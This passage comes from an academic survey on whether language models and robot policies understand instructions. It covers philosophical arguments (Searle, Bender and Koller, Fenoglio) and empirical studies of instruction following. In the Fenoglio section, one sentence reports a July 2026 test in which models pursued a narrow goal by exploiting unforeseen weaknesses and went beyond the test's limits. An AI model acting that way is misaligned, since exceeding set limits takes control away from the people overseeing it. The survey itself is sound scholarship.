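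Sloman (1985) disputes the fourth premise in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* He thinks Searle refuted only the extreme claim that anything that runs the right program understands. He argues that it also matters how a system produces its behaviour. The man in Searle's room could get bored or make slips while working through millions of steps, so the room would be less reliable than a computer.

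Sloman also denies that there is a sharp line between things that understand and things that don't. He lists conditions that people typically meet when they use symbols with understanding, and argues that the ordinary computers of his day already met several of them:

- Symbols stand for actions. Roughly, a symbol S denotes action A for a user U if S makes U do A.
- The meaning of a complex instruction depends on its parts and how they fit together.
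- An "if" makes an action depend on whether something is the case.

Programs from artificial intelligence research met more of the conditions for understanding. Some could detect and correct errors in their stored information. In simple cases, planning programs could use the same expression to store a fact, query whether it was true, or set it as a goal. This is close to combining one content with different forces.

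The condition about actions is very weak by itself. If the words "Milk me sugar" cause a listener to gape, the condition would make them an order to gape. Sloman can reply that understanding depends on how many of the conditions a system meets. He also says computers fell short because nothing they processed mattered to them. He thinks a machine without desires of its own could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but that nobody should trust it to look after children. This resembles the orientation requirement, except that Sloman thinks having purposes adds to a machine's understanding but isn't needed for it to understand at all.

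### What the octopus lacks

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, object to how language models learn, not to programs as such. They define meaning as a set of pairs,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers use expressions to get across. Each pair (e, i) links an expression to an intent. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it, and the intent of "Open the window!" concerns a window, not words. Their argument is then:

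1. To understand an instruction is to recover the speaker's intent, which concerns something outside language.
2. Text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn which expressions go with which intents.
3. Language models learn only from text.
4. So language models can't learn to understand instructions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* traces this worry to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared such a learner to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

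Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk easily. Then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how the building went. The octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply often followed similar messages. Later a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to send.

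In the catapult example, the octopus can't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts. If someone showed it a coconut, a rope and a mango, it couldn't tell which was which, so it also couldn't tell whether anyone had followed the instructions. Bender and Koller allow that it might have some way of building things underwater, so the problem isn't a lack of hands.

In the bear example, the islander asks the octopus for a plan in words, not to build or identify anything. Bender and Koller say that producing a plan requires connecting words to things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking. Only the connection has to do with meaning, so someone who knows exactly what bears and sticks are might also fail to think of a plan.

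The bear question can serve as a test because it requires only a text answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar question, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current language models produce sensible answers to such questions. Bender and Koller could say that giving sensible advice isn't understanding, but they also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. A better reply would be that current models have learned from more than text.

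Other critics dispute the second premise. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the statistics of text contain an implicit kind of grounding, because networks that learn from text, images or sound arrange concepts in similar ways. If so, the octopus has something like an unlabeled map of the islands. It might need only a few examples to match the map to them, but without any it couldn't tell which point stood for coconuts.

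*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that "understanding" has several meanings. If it means knowing how things are related, text is obviously enough to learn it from. If it means being able to act in the world, a learner also needs motor skills and must connect them with words. The paper also notes that an octopus that cuts a cable because it is lonely must already have some idea of communication.

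The third premise is no longer true of the models people use. Many have learned from images paired with text. Developers also train a model by running the code that it writes and rewarding programs that work, and by using people's ratings of its answers. Bender and Koller accept that such data can make a difference. They argue that a model trained only on Java programs couldn't learn what the programs do, but that pairing programs with tests of their output provides "partial grounding". Pictures link "coconut" to how coconuts look, running code links a command to its effect, and ratings link a request to whether people were satisfied with the response, but none of these shows a model how heavy a coconut feels.

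Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks that training on people's feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its grasp of meaning largely unchanged. But his evidence is that earlier GPT models had similar abilities before this training, which gives little support to Bender and Koller's argument.

### Meaning something by one's words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in two steps:

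1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of this kind.
3. So what language models produce is meaningless.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "a bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she said seems to depend on what she intended. Even the choice between British and Canadian English needs an intention, since "boot" can refer to part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English.

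Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that a speaker can borrow meaning from a community. If Lucy reads on a website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats it, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. A language model learns "Peano" from people who used the name for Peano, so its outputs may refer to him too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name's meaning also requires intending to refer to the same person as the people one learned it from. In an example from Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

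The second premise is more open to objection, because the intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are quite modest. A speaker has such an intention if, for example, an inner representation of the animal leads her to say "bat". They argue that a language model has nothing like this, because it encodes "bat" as the same numbers whatever the word means. The numbers that enter the network are the same, but Schüle explains that such networks go on to represent "play" differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play".

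Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a deeper objection, which is that training would have produced the same network if English words had meant something completely different but people had written the same strings of letters. This seems right. But philosophers who think that meaning depends partly on the outside world similarly say that a person's brain could be in the same state in a world where lakes contained some other liquid that looked like water. They conclude that what a thought is about depends partly on its history. A network also has a history, so what its states are about could depend partly on that history.

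That conclusion is about a model's outputs, but an instruction is an input, and the user's intentions give it meaning. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) provides some evidence on whether a model can recover that meaning. It tested 12 models on sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is," which are odd to assert but not contradictory. The models mostly recognized the oddness, but they seemed to rely on a remembered rule rather than on reasoning about the speaker. So a correct judgment about an utterance may not show that a model has worked out what the speaker intends. The study tested statements, not instructions, and it notes that larger commercial models may differ.

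### Standing in a practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, puts less weight on intentions than on answering for what one says. If a man tells his neighbour that the shop is open, she can ask how he knows and blame him if it is shut. Fenoglio argues that exchanges with language models are one-sided in three ways. Only people judge whether an output is correct, only people answer for the consequences, and an output counts for something only if people take it up. His argument about understanding can be put like this:

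1. Understanding is a status that someone has within a practice whose members hold each other to account.
2. Language models don't have this status.
3. So language models don't understand.

Fenoglio's account resembles Kripke's community view of rules. On his account, no behaviour could show that a model understands instructions, and making a model more capable brings it no closer to understanding them. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the status that understanding requires.

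Reto Gubelmann also thinks that meaning rests on a community's norms. But according to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025), he argues that models can in principle learn these norms from the traces they leave in training text. Fenoglio would say that matching a norm isn't the same as being answerable to it.

The first premise is the weak point. The FBI agents who listened to Tony Soprano's call could understand his orders, although nobody in the gang held them to account. Fenoglio could reply that the agents answer to other people elsewhere. But that would mean standing in one practice lets them understand instructions in another, and he would need to explain why a system without standing couldn't learn to do the same from a record of what people say and do. His account also fits a model's answers better than the instructions it is given, because he says that the receiver completes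 communication, and the model is the receiver when a person gives it an instruction.

### Understanding by degrees

All three arguments treat understanding as something a system either has or lacks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat it as a matter of grasping connections and look for mechanisms that could do this. They distinguish three levels:

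- **Conceptual understanding:** the model connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** it connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- **Principled understanding:** it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

For the first level, Beckmann and Queloz cite a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers forced the activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The pattern therefore affects what the model does, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. Beckmann and Queloz add that training may have given the pattern the function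 of representing the bridge, in which case using it for anything else is a mistake.

The evidence for the third level includes grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, seems to learn nothing more for a long time, and then suddenly starts to get new cases right. Its internal workings usually also become simpler, and it seems to have replaced the memorized answers with a rule.

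These findings make it hard to maintain that a language model only counts which words follow which, and they suggest that a model can have the kind of inner representation that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because Claude 3 Sonnet had learned from pictures as well as text. They also don't show that every correct answer comes from understanding. Beckmann and Queloz stress that simple shortcuts survive alongside the better mechanisms, so we have to ask which mechanism handles a particular task. A representation of the bridge helps a model identify what an instruction is about, but not whether anyone is asking for anything.

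### Translating a sentence and tying a knot

A language model can carry out the instruction "translate this sentence into French" because the act requested is producing text. If someone sends it a picture and types "tie this knot", the act requested is bodily, and the model can only describe how to do it, which doesn't carry out the instruction. A model that operates a computer falls in between, because the text it produces can change things other than text.

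| Instruction | What would comply | What the words must connect with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Spell this word backwards" | Text | Letters |
| "Translate this sentence" | Text | Two languages, and perhaps what the sentence is about |
| "Delete the old file" | A change on a computer | Files the model can list and open |
| "Tie this knot" | A knot in a rope | Ropes and hands |

The model's inability to tie the knot doesn't show that it fails to understand the request, any more than the coach's ruined knees show a lack of understanding. Sloman compares a program that has only a screen to a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen. He thinks the program could refer to the same world as one with cameras and arms, because other people can provide the causal link, but only if its inner workings are rich enough to support seeing and handling things. A good description of the knot is weak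 evidence of this, since the model could be repeating a sailing manual. If someone said that her knot kept slipping and the model worked out which end she had passed the wrong way, that would be better evidence.

The octopus argument is much weaker for instructions that can be carried out in text. The octopus never saw anyone build a catapult, but one islander must sometimes have typed "spell that for me", and the other must have spelled the word. The octopus therefore saw both the instruction and the act that carried it out, just as a model trained on Java programs sees their tests.

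Translation is harder to classify. Bender and Koller consider programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They say that if such programs became accurate enough, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding the original sentence or its translation. That may be right, but understanding a sentence is different from understanding the request to translate it. A human translator who correctly translates "fasten the futtock to the keel" without knowing what a futtock is has still understood the request.

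Files are even less like the coconuts in Bender and Koller's octopus example, because a model can inspect and change files, whereas the octopus couldn't do either with coconuts. Bender and Koller themselves list computer file systems among the things that people's intents can be about. A model that receives the instruction "delete the old file" can list the files, open two of them to see which is older, delete one and check that it has gone.

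Searle would say that his argument covers every row of the table. The man could send the command that deletes a file, or move the arm that ties the knot, without knowing it. But textual acts are a problem for his thought experiment, because they happen inside the room. If certain shapes always lead the man to copy the next shape three times, he may begin to guess that they mean "write this three times". Searle could reply that the rules might split the task into steps so small that the man wouldn't notice the pattern, and that if he did work it out, he would be using his own mind and not the program.

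Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument counts most against the claim that models can carry out textual tasks, where the octopus argument counts least. A meaningless command can still delete a file, but a meaningless string isn't a translation. On their view, no model has ever translated a sentence. They would say that a model's output has only "ersatz meaning", which readers give it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. But a traveller who asks a model to put her order into French can show the output to a waiter and get the dish she wanted. If ersatz meaning is enough for everything she wanted the translation for, it is hard to see what part of her request the model left undone.

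Fenoglio's argument applies to all these acts. He describes models that act on computers as carrying out delegated human agency, since people set the goals and limits. He discusses a July 2026 incident in which models in a test pursued a narrow goal by exploiting unforeseen weaknesses and went beyond the test's limits. In his view, people remained answerable throughout. But this doesn't settle whether the models understood what the testers wanted. A company also answers for its employees' mistakes, even though the employees can understand instructions.

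## What language models do with an instruction

Anything that responds to what it receives maps inputs to outputs, including an adult who hears "put the red cup on the shelf" and puts it there. So when people who doubt that language models understand instructions say, as they often do, that a model only maps inputs to outputs, their objection has to be about how the model gets from one to the other. It might look up a stored answer, follow surface statistics about words, or form an internal representation of the task.

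### Tables, word statistics and tasks

A stored table pairs each input with an output. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that holds conversations using such a table. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

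The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, because how a system produces the behaviour also matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals that it lacks intelligence.

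Nobody could build a complete table, even for short requests. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of 20-word strings is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

Most of these strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, there would still be 10⁵⁰ to store. A machine that wrote a billion billion entries every second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to store them all.

This shows that a language model can't be a complete table, though it doesn't refute Block, who claims only that his machine is possible "in principle". The model may have memorized answers to common requests, but it must handle most new ones in some other way.

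A language model could rely on surface statistics, meaning patterns in which words tend to appear near each other. If someone asked for three fruits that aren't red, a program that used only these patterns might well answer "strawberries", because people often write about red strawberries. It would do better with most everyday requests, since the words in a request and in a good answer usually appear together. Even a bare list of the words in each instruction helped Riveland and Pouget's network with new tasks.

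A model might instead form a representation of the task, meaning internal activity that reflects what the speaker is asking for, however they word it, and that affects how the model processes whatever comes next. The model could have learned to do this from the statistics of text, so learning from statistics doesn't settle which of these things it does.

### Early doubts

There used to be good evidence that models made little use of their instructions' meaning. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models pairs of sentences and tested whether they could tell if the second followed from the first. Some prompts asked for this judgment. Others asked a different question, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, or put an irrelevant remark about how long to boil fish flakes for stock between the two sentences.

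Models given a few examples of the task learned it as fast with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions, and this included GPT-3, the largest model in the study. T0++ had been tuned to follow instructions and received no examples. When a prompt asked it whether the sentence was grammatical, 78% of its answers were correct for a different question, whether the second sentence followed from the first. It scored the same with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model answering the question in the prompt would always have said yes and scored about 53%.

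Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, then gave prompts like these to people. When the prompt was irrelevant, people also tended to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. That is a natural guess about what the experimenter wants, so doing well with the remark about fish flakes doesn't show a lack of understanding. But when a prompt asked a different question, people answered that question, and most of the models didn't. GPT-4 came closest to the people but was inconsistent. When one prompt asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, it still judged whether one followed from the other.

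Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined what models gain from instruction tuning. They tuned one copy of a small model on hundreds of tasks with full descriptions. For another copy, they cut each description down to the list of possible answers, or removed it entirely if the task had no fixed set of answers. The two copies did about equally well on new tasks.

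Kung and Peng found that on tasks with a fixed set of answers, a model with a little tuning scored 43%, while a program that picked at random from the allowed answers scored 42.6%. Tuning had mostly taught the model to give an answer of the right form, which it did 27% of the time before tuning and 97% after seeing one example per task. But they also tested Alpaca, then a newer model, on tasks that required it to write its own answer. Its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the task descriptions, so it was using the descriptions.

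Guessing works only when a task has a short list of possible answers, and much of what people now ask of models does not. Nobody could translate a program like Bun into another programming language by learning the right form for an answer and then guessing. Models have also improved a great deal, so these early results are no longer a reason to think that models generally ignore what instructions mean.

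### Languages that nobody has written in

"Stochastic parrot" is a popular label for the idea that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in words. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested models on instructions whose correct responses look nothing like ordinary text. They described the rules of invented languages but gave no examples of correct output. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five models, counting one Qwen3 model twice, once with written reasoning before its answer and once without.

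One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English. The researchers first asked for an ordinary English story. In a second prompt, they showed the model a list of the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story. In a third, they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list:

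| Model | No list | List shown | List prescribed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is low because it includes the reasoning, which was in ordinary English. In the stories alone, the share was 62.9%.

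Whether the prompt prescribed the rare letter pairs or only showed them made a large difference for every model except Llama, which suggests that those models weren't simply repeating letters they had just seen. For Llama, the only model without instruction tuning, the difference was too small to be reliable. Exposure had some effect too, since all the models used the rare pairs more after seeing the list than without it. The prompts also differed in more than this instruction, so it may not explain the whole gap.

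Surface statistics might explain this result if descriptions of strange languages are usually followed by strange letters. They explain the next experiment less well. Models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instruction also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, the pairs became less similar in every model. Surface statistics would favour related pairs, because verbs that appear close together in English are usually related.

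The hardest experiment was a translation task with about 15 rules. In one invented language, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied the endings from one language to the other would have changed every tense. A second translation task used digits and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt.

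Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes got a translation exactly right. On the version with digits, its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama scored 0. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for pieces of their prompts and answers and found almost none, so Qwen3 probably had not memorized the answers.

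The study is good evidence that some models respond to what an instruction prescribes even when surface statistics favour a different response. The scores with digits show that familiar forms still help them a great deal. That alone doesn't suggest a lack of understanding, since people would probably also find it harder to write in digits.

### Looking for the task inside a model

Zimmerman and colleagues studied only what models produced. In *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues looked for representations of instructions inside OLMo-2. They compared its base version with versions trained further to follow instructions. Four of their eight tasks came in pairs that applied different instructions to the same words. Given "hot", for example, the model had to produce the comparative, "hotter", under one instruction and the opposite, "cold", under another. The other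 tasks included counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

Their patching experiment worked like this:

1. They ran the network on an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by "hot". They recorded its activity at the full stop that ended the instruction.
2. They ran it on "hot" with only a meaningless filler in front, so that nothing in the input specified a task.
3. They repeated the second run but copied the recorded activity into the place of the filler.
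4. They checked whether the right answer, "cold", had moved up in the network's ranking of possible next words.

OLMo-2 had already formed a compact representation of the task before it reached "hot", the word it had to apply the task to. The model processes text from left to right, so its activity at the full stop before "hot" couldn't depend on that word. The researchers call these representations instruction vectors because they are lists of numbers.

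A network processes text in successive stages, called layers. Copying activity from two layers at once often helped much more than the effects of copying each one alone would add up to. A researcher who copied activity from only one layer at a time could therefore miss a representation that the network was using.

The researchers also reworded each of the paired instructions in 200 ways. Probes could then identify the task from the network's activity more than 98% of the time. Different wordings of the same instruction probably share some words, so the probes may have partly detected vocabulary. Patching is stronger evidence because it changed which answer the network favoured.

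Finally, the researchers traced how information travelled from the instruction to the answer by recording which attention heads were active. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. Different instructions activated mostly the same heads in the early layers but different heads in the later layers. The researchers conclude that the instruction vector selects how the network processes the rest of the input.

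In one two-sentence instruction, the first sentence was a request to say whether an animal can fly, and the second was a request to answer "yes" or "no". Most of the important paths started at the end of the first sentence, where the main request was already complete. The researchers traced paths only in versions of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, because tracing takes so much memory. These models are very small by current standards, so larger ones may work differently.

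The base version also formed task representations, and probes could tell them apart just as well. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for these representations to select later processing. Their evidence is indirect. They found that the base and tuned versions relied on different layers, and that the tuned versions spread their representations more widely. But the base versions also seem to show the difference between early and late layers.

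### Following instructions without instruction tuning

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give another reason to doubt that tuning creates the ability to follow instructions. They trained base models on about 1,000 good responses without the requests they answered. They also trained models on a single kind of text, such as poems. Another language model then compared these models' answers with those of a normally tuned model. A score of 50% would mean that the answers were equally good.

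| Change to the base model Llama-2-7B | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on responses without requests | 43.3% |
| Training only on school maths problems | 23.7% |
| Training only on poems | 22.9% |
| Training only on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |

A model trained only to write poems could still write a recipe when asked. Even more surprisingly, three handwritten rules also got a model to follow instructions. The rules gradually made the answer more likely to end, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. None of them depended on what a request meant, so the model must already have been able to connect requests with suitable responses.

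When the researchers also checked this directly, the base model gave a request's own response a higher probability than another request's response 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the normally tuned model. Llama-2's developers might have included instructions and responses in its original training text, but the researchers got similar results with an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately done so.

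Base models seem to learn which responses fit which requests from people's writing, which is full of both. Tuning then mainly makes such responses more likely than other continuations. This complicates the functional account of directives, according to which only a tuned model plausibly has states whose function is to get a request carried out. Tuning may give that function to a mechanism that previously served only to predict text.

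### Rules that go on

A model may represent a task correctly and still fail to keep applying it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) start from Kripke's sceptic, who suggested that Carla might have meant "quus" by "plus". They argue that success on any finite set of tests doesn't establish that a model has learned a rule. They therefore propose testing abstraction and recursion, two abilities that rules depend on, and try this on ten models.

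To test abstraction, they gave models school maths problems. In one of them, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a general formula, here (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 parts, keeps 89 and 53 for other purposes, and sells the rest for $17 each:

(347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485

When two versions of Qwen3 solved the new problems directly, the larger scored 91.6% and the smaller 90.2%. But when they had to use their own formulas, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller only 72.0%. With a much wider range of numbers, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Of the 191 correct formulas the larger model had written, it got the right result from 181 with the original numbers but from only 90 with the wider range.

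To test recursion, the researchers described a procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time and asked the models to write out every step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. It wrote out the steps correctly for only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right.

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models haven't fully learned to use abstraction or recursion. The errors with large numbers are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the instructions. A model that writes the correct formula and then miscalculates seems to have understood them, and people make mistakes in long sums too.

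The result about the steps is more telling because the researchers had asked for a particular method, so using it was one of the compliance conditions. In most of its correct five-digit sums, the model reached the right total without carrying out that method properly. As with Ben, who moved the soup when the timer beeped, anyone who checked only the outcome would have missed the failure. The models named in the results, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 families, are well behind the strongest current ones, so newer models may do better.

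### Many instructions at once

Models that follow one instruction well often fail when given several at once. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on requests with up to 12 constraints. One request might ask for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters and mentions "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Simple programs checked the answers.

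GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, met every constraint in more than half of its answers when given up to six constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped below half at six, and 12 of the models did so at three or fewer. Stronger models have come out since.

Part of the decline is simple arithmetic. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all eight of them

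0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were in fact nearly independent. But each constraint also became harder to meet when there were others. On average, models met a single constraint about 72% of the time when it was the only one, and about 41% of the time when it was one of eight. Asking the models to plan first didn't help. Letting them correct their answers or try five times delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints.

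Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, instead find that tension between instructions is an important cause of the decline. This can be reconciled with Vasileva's result, because she discarded combinations of constraints that no text could satisfy. At 12 constraints, these were about 98% of the combinations her program drew. Her requests therefore probably contained less conflict than the lists of instructions people write in practice.

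The type of instruction matters as well as the number. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini, a much older and smaller model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text with others. It could handle about 37 such rules with 95% of the replacements correct. That is weaker by Vasileva's standard, because a model that applied 37 rules once each, with independent failures, would get everything right only about 15% of the time. Replacing a word requires attention only to that part of the text, whereas keeping to an exact number of sentences requires keeping track of the whole text. Vasileva found that models' performance declined about twice as fast on structural constraints as on constraints about particular words.

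Other researchers found a similar decline. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords. The strongest models did well until the number of keywords reached a certain level, then got worse quickly. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on more realistic instructions for agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly.

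### Knowing what to do and managing to do it

Most of these tests measure only whether the model carries out the instruction, which is one mark of understanding. When a model fails, the score doesn't usually show whether it misunderstood the instruction or just couldn't carry it out. A few of the results help separate the two.

Vasileva also gave partial credit, so an answer with 48 words instead of 50 fails the constraint but scores about 0.96. The constraints with the largest gaps between partial credit and full success were also those on which performance dropped most as she added others. A model that writes 48 words has almost certainly registered the request for 50. Its failure resembles goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but don't follow it.

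Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted how often OLMo-2 gave the right type of answer, even if the answer was wrong. For example, a model given "flamingo" and told to state the animal's colour might answer "green", which is the wrong colour but the right type of answer. Most of the models gave the right type of answer more than half the time on most of the tasks. Kung and Peng treated the form of an answer as a superficial pattern, and in their experiment it often was. In the paired tasks, however, the word stayed the same while the instruction changed, so the model could work out the right type of answer only from the instruction.

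There is less evidence about the other marks. A base model shows a weak form of recognizing compliance when it prefers the right response to a request over a response to a different request. Vasileva's finding that models gained little from correcting their own answers suggests that the stronger form is less reliable, though a model might notice a mistake and be unable to fix it. Writing a correct formula for Janet's eggs involves choosing a means and comes close to explaining what the task requires. The tests of coding agents with incomplete requests are better evidence about whether models notice missing information. None of this shows whether a model can distinguish an instruction given to it from one quoted in a document.

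A model can do all of these tasks by producing text, which it has practised extensively, so they can't show whether understanding requires a repertoire of practised abilities. But they do give some reason to separate understanding from success. OLMo-2 formed a representation of the task before it had anything to apply the task to, and so did its base version, although base models usually answer requests poorly. Someone who thinks understanding requires such a repertoire can reply that a base model has already practised continuing millions of texts in which people ask for things and get them.

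## Robots that have the skill but do not follow the words

A robot arm that picks up the blue cup when someone asks for the red one has the skill to pick up a cup but does not follow the instruction. Researchers have recently found failures like this in many robot policies, including some that succeed at more than 95% of the tasks they practised.

### Learning from demonstrations

To teach a robot by demonstration, a person steers it through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and movements. For *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,000 demonstrations this way, 250 for each of eight groceries. In each one, an operator picked up the only object on the table and put it in a bin. Each recording came with an instruction, such as "place ketchup in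 the bin".

At each moment in the recordings, the network then predicts the next short run of movements. Training adjusts the network to make the operator's actual movements more probable. Nothing in this procedure specifically rewards the network for using the instruction. The images also change throughout a demonstration, while the instruction stays the same. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that a network trained this way may use the words mainly to identify the task and get everything else from the images.

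Often the network doesn't need the words even to identify the task, because operators tend to set up a scene and repeat one task in it. If every scene with a can and an open drawer comes from a demonstration of putting the can in the drawer, the picture gives the task away. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a carry about each other once the scene v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. If a scene appears with four equally likely instructions, the right side is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the instruction can add at most 2 bits of information about what to do. If the scene always appears with the same instruction, the right side is 0 and the instruction adds nothing.

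Lian and colleagues trained a policy without any instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a similar policy that had instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the three parts of LIBERO where each scene has one task, the policy without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. In the fourth part, LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share a scene, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the policy with instructions.

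This shows that a policy can often manage without instructions, but a policy that is given them might still use them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the instructions from policies that had been trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0, an earlier policy from the same company. So policies differ a great deal in how much they depend on the words.

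In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx". The arm still picked up the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements. When they kept the original instruction but removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. The response to "xxx" isn't so strange by itself, since a waiter who can't make out what a regular customer said may bring the usual. A better test is an instruction that clearly asks for something else.

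### Asking for the milk

In a test reported in *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the object in the instruction. For example, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" might become a request for the milk, which was in view and within reach. In the simulated tests, the training demonstrations had included every object named in the new instructions.

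They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two policies that had also learned to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table shows how often each policy went for an object, and in brackets how often it completed the task with that object:

| Setting | Policy | Object now named | Original object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% (11.5%) | 86.5% (69.5%) |
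| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% (0.5%) | 96.5% (90.9%) |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% (0.0%) | 98.3% (95.0%) |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% (1.3%) | 96.3% (84.4%) |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% (5.8%) | 80.8% (74.2%) |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% (3.3%) | 94.2% (90.8%) |

All four policies mostly carried out an instruction that nobody had given them, and they usually did it well.

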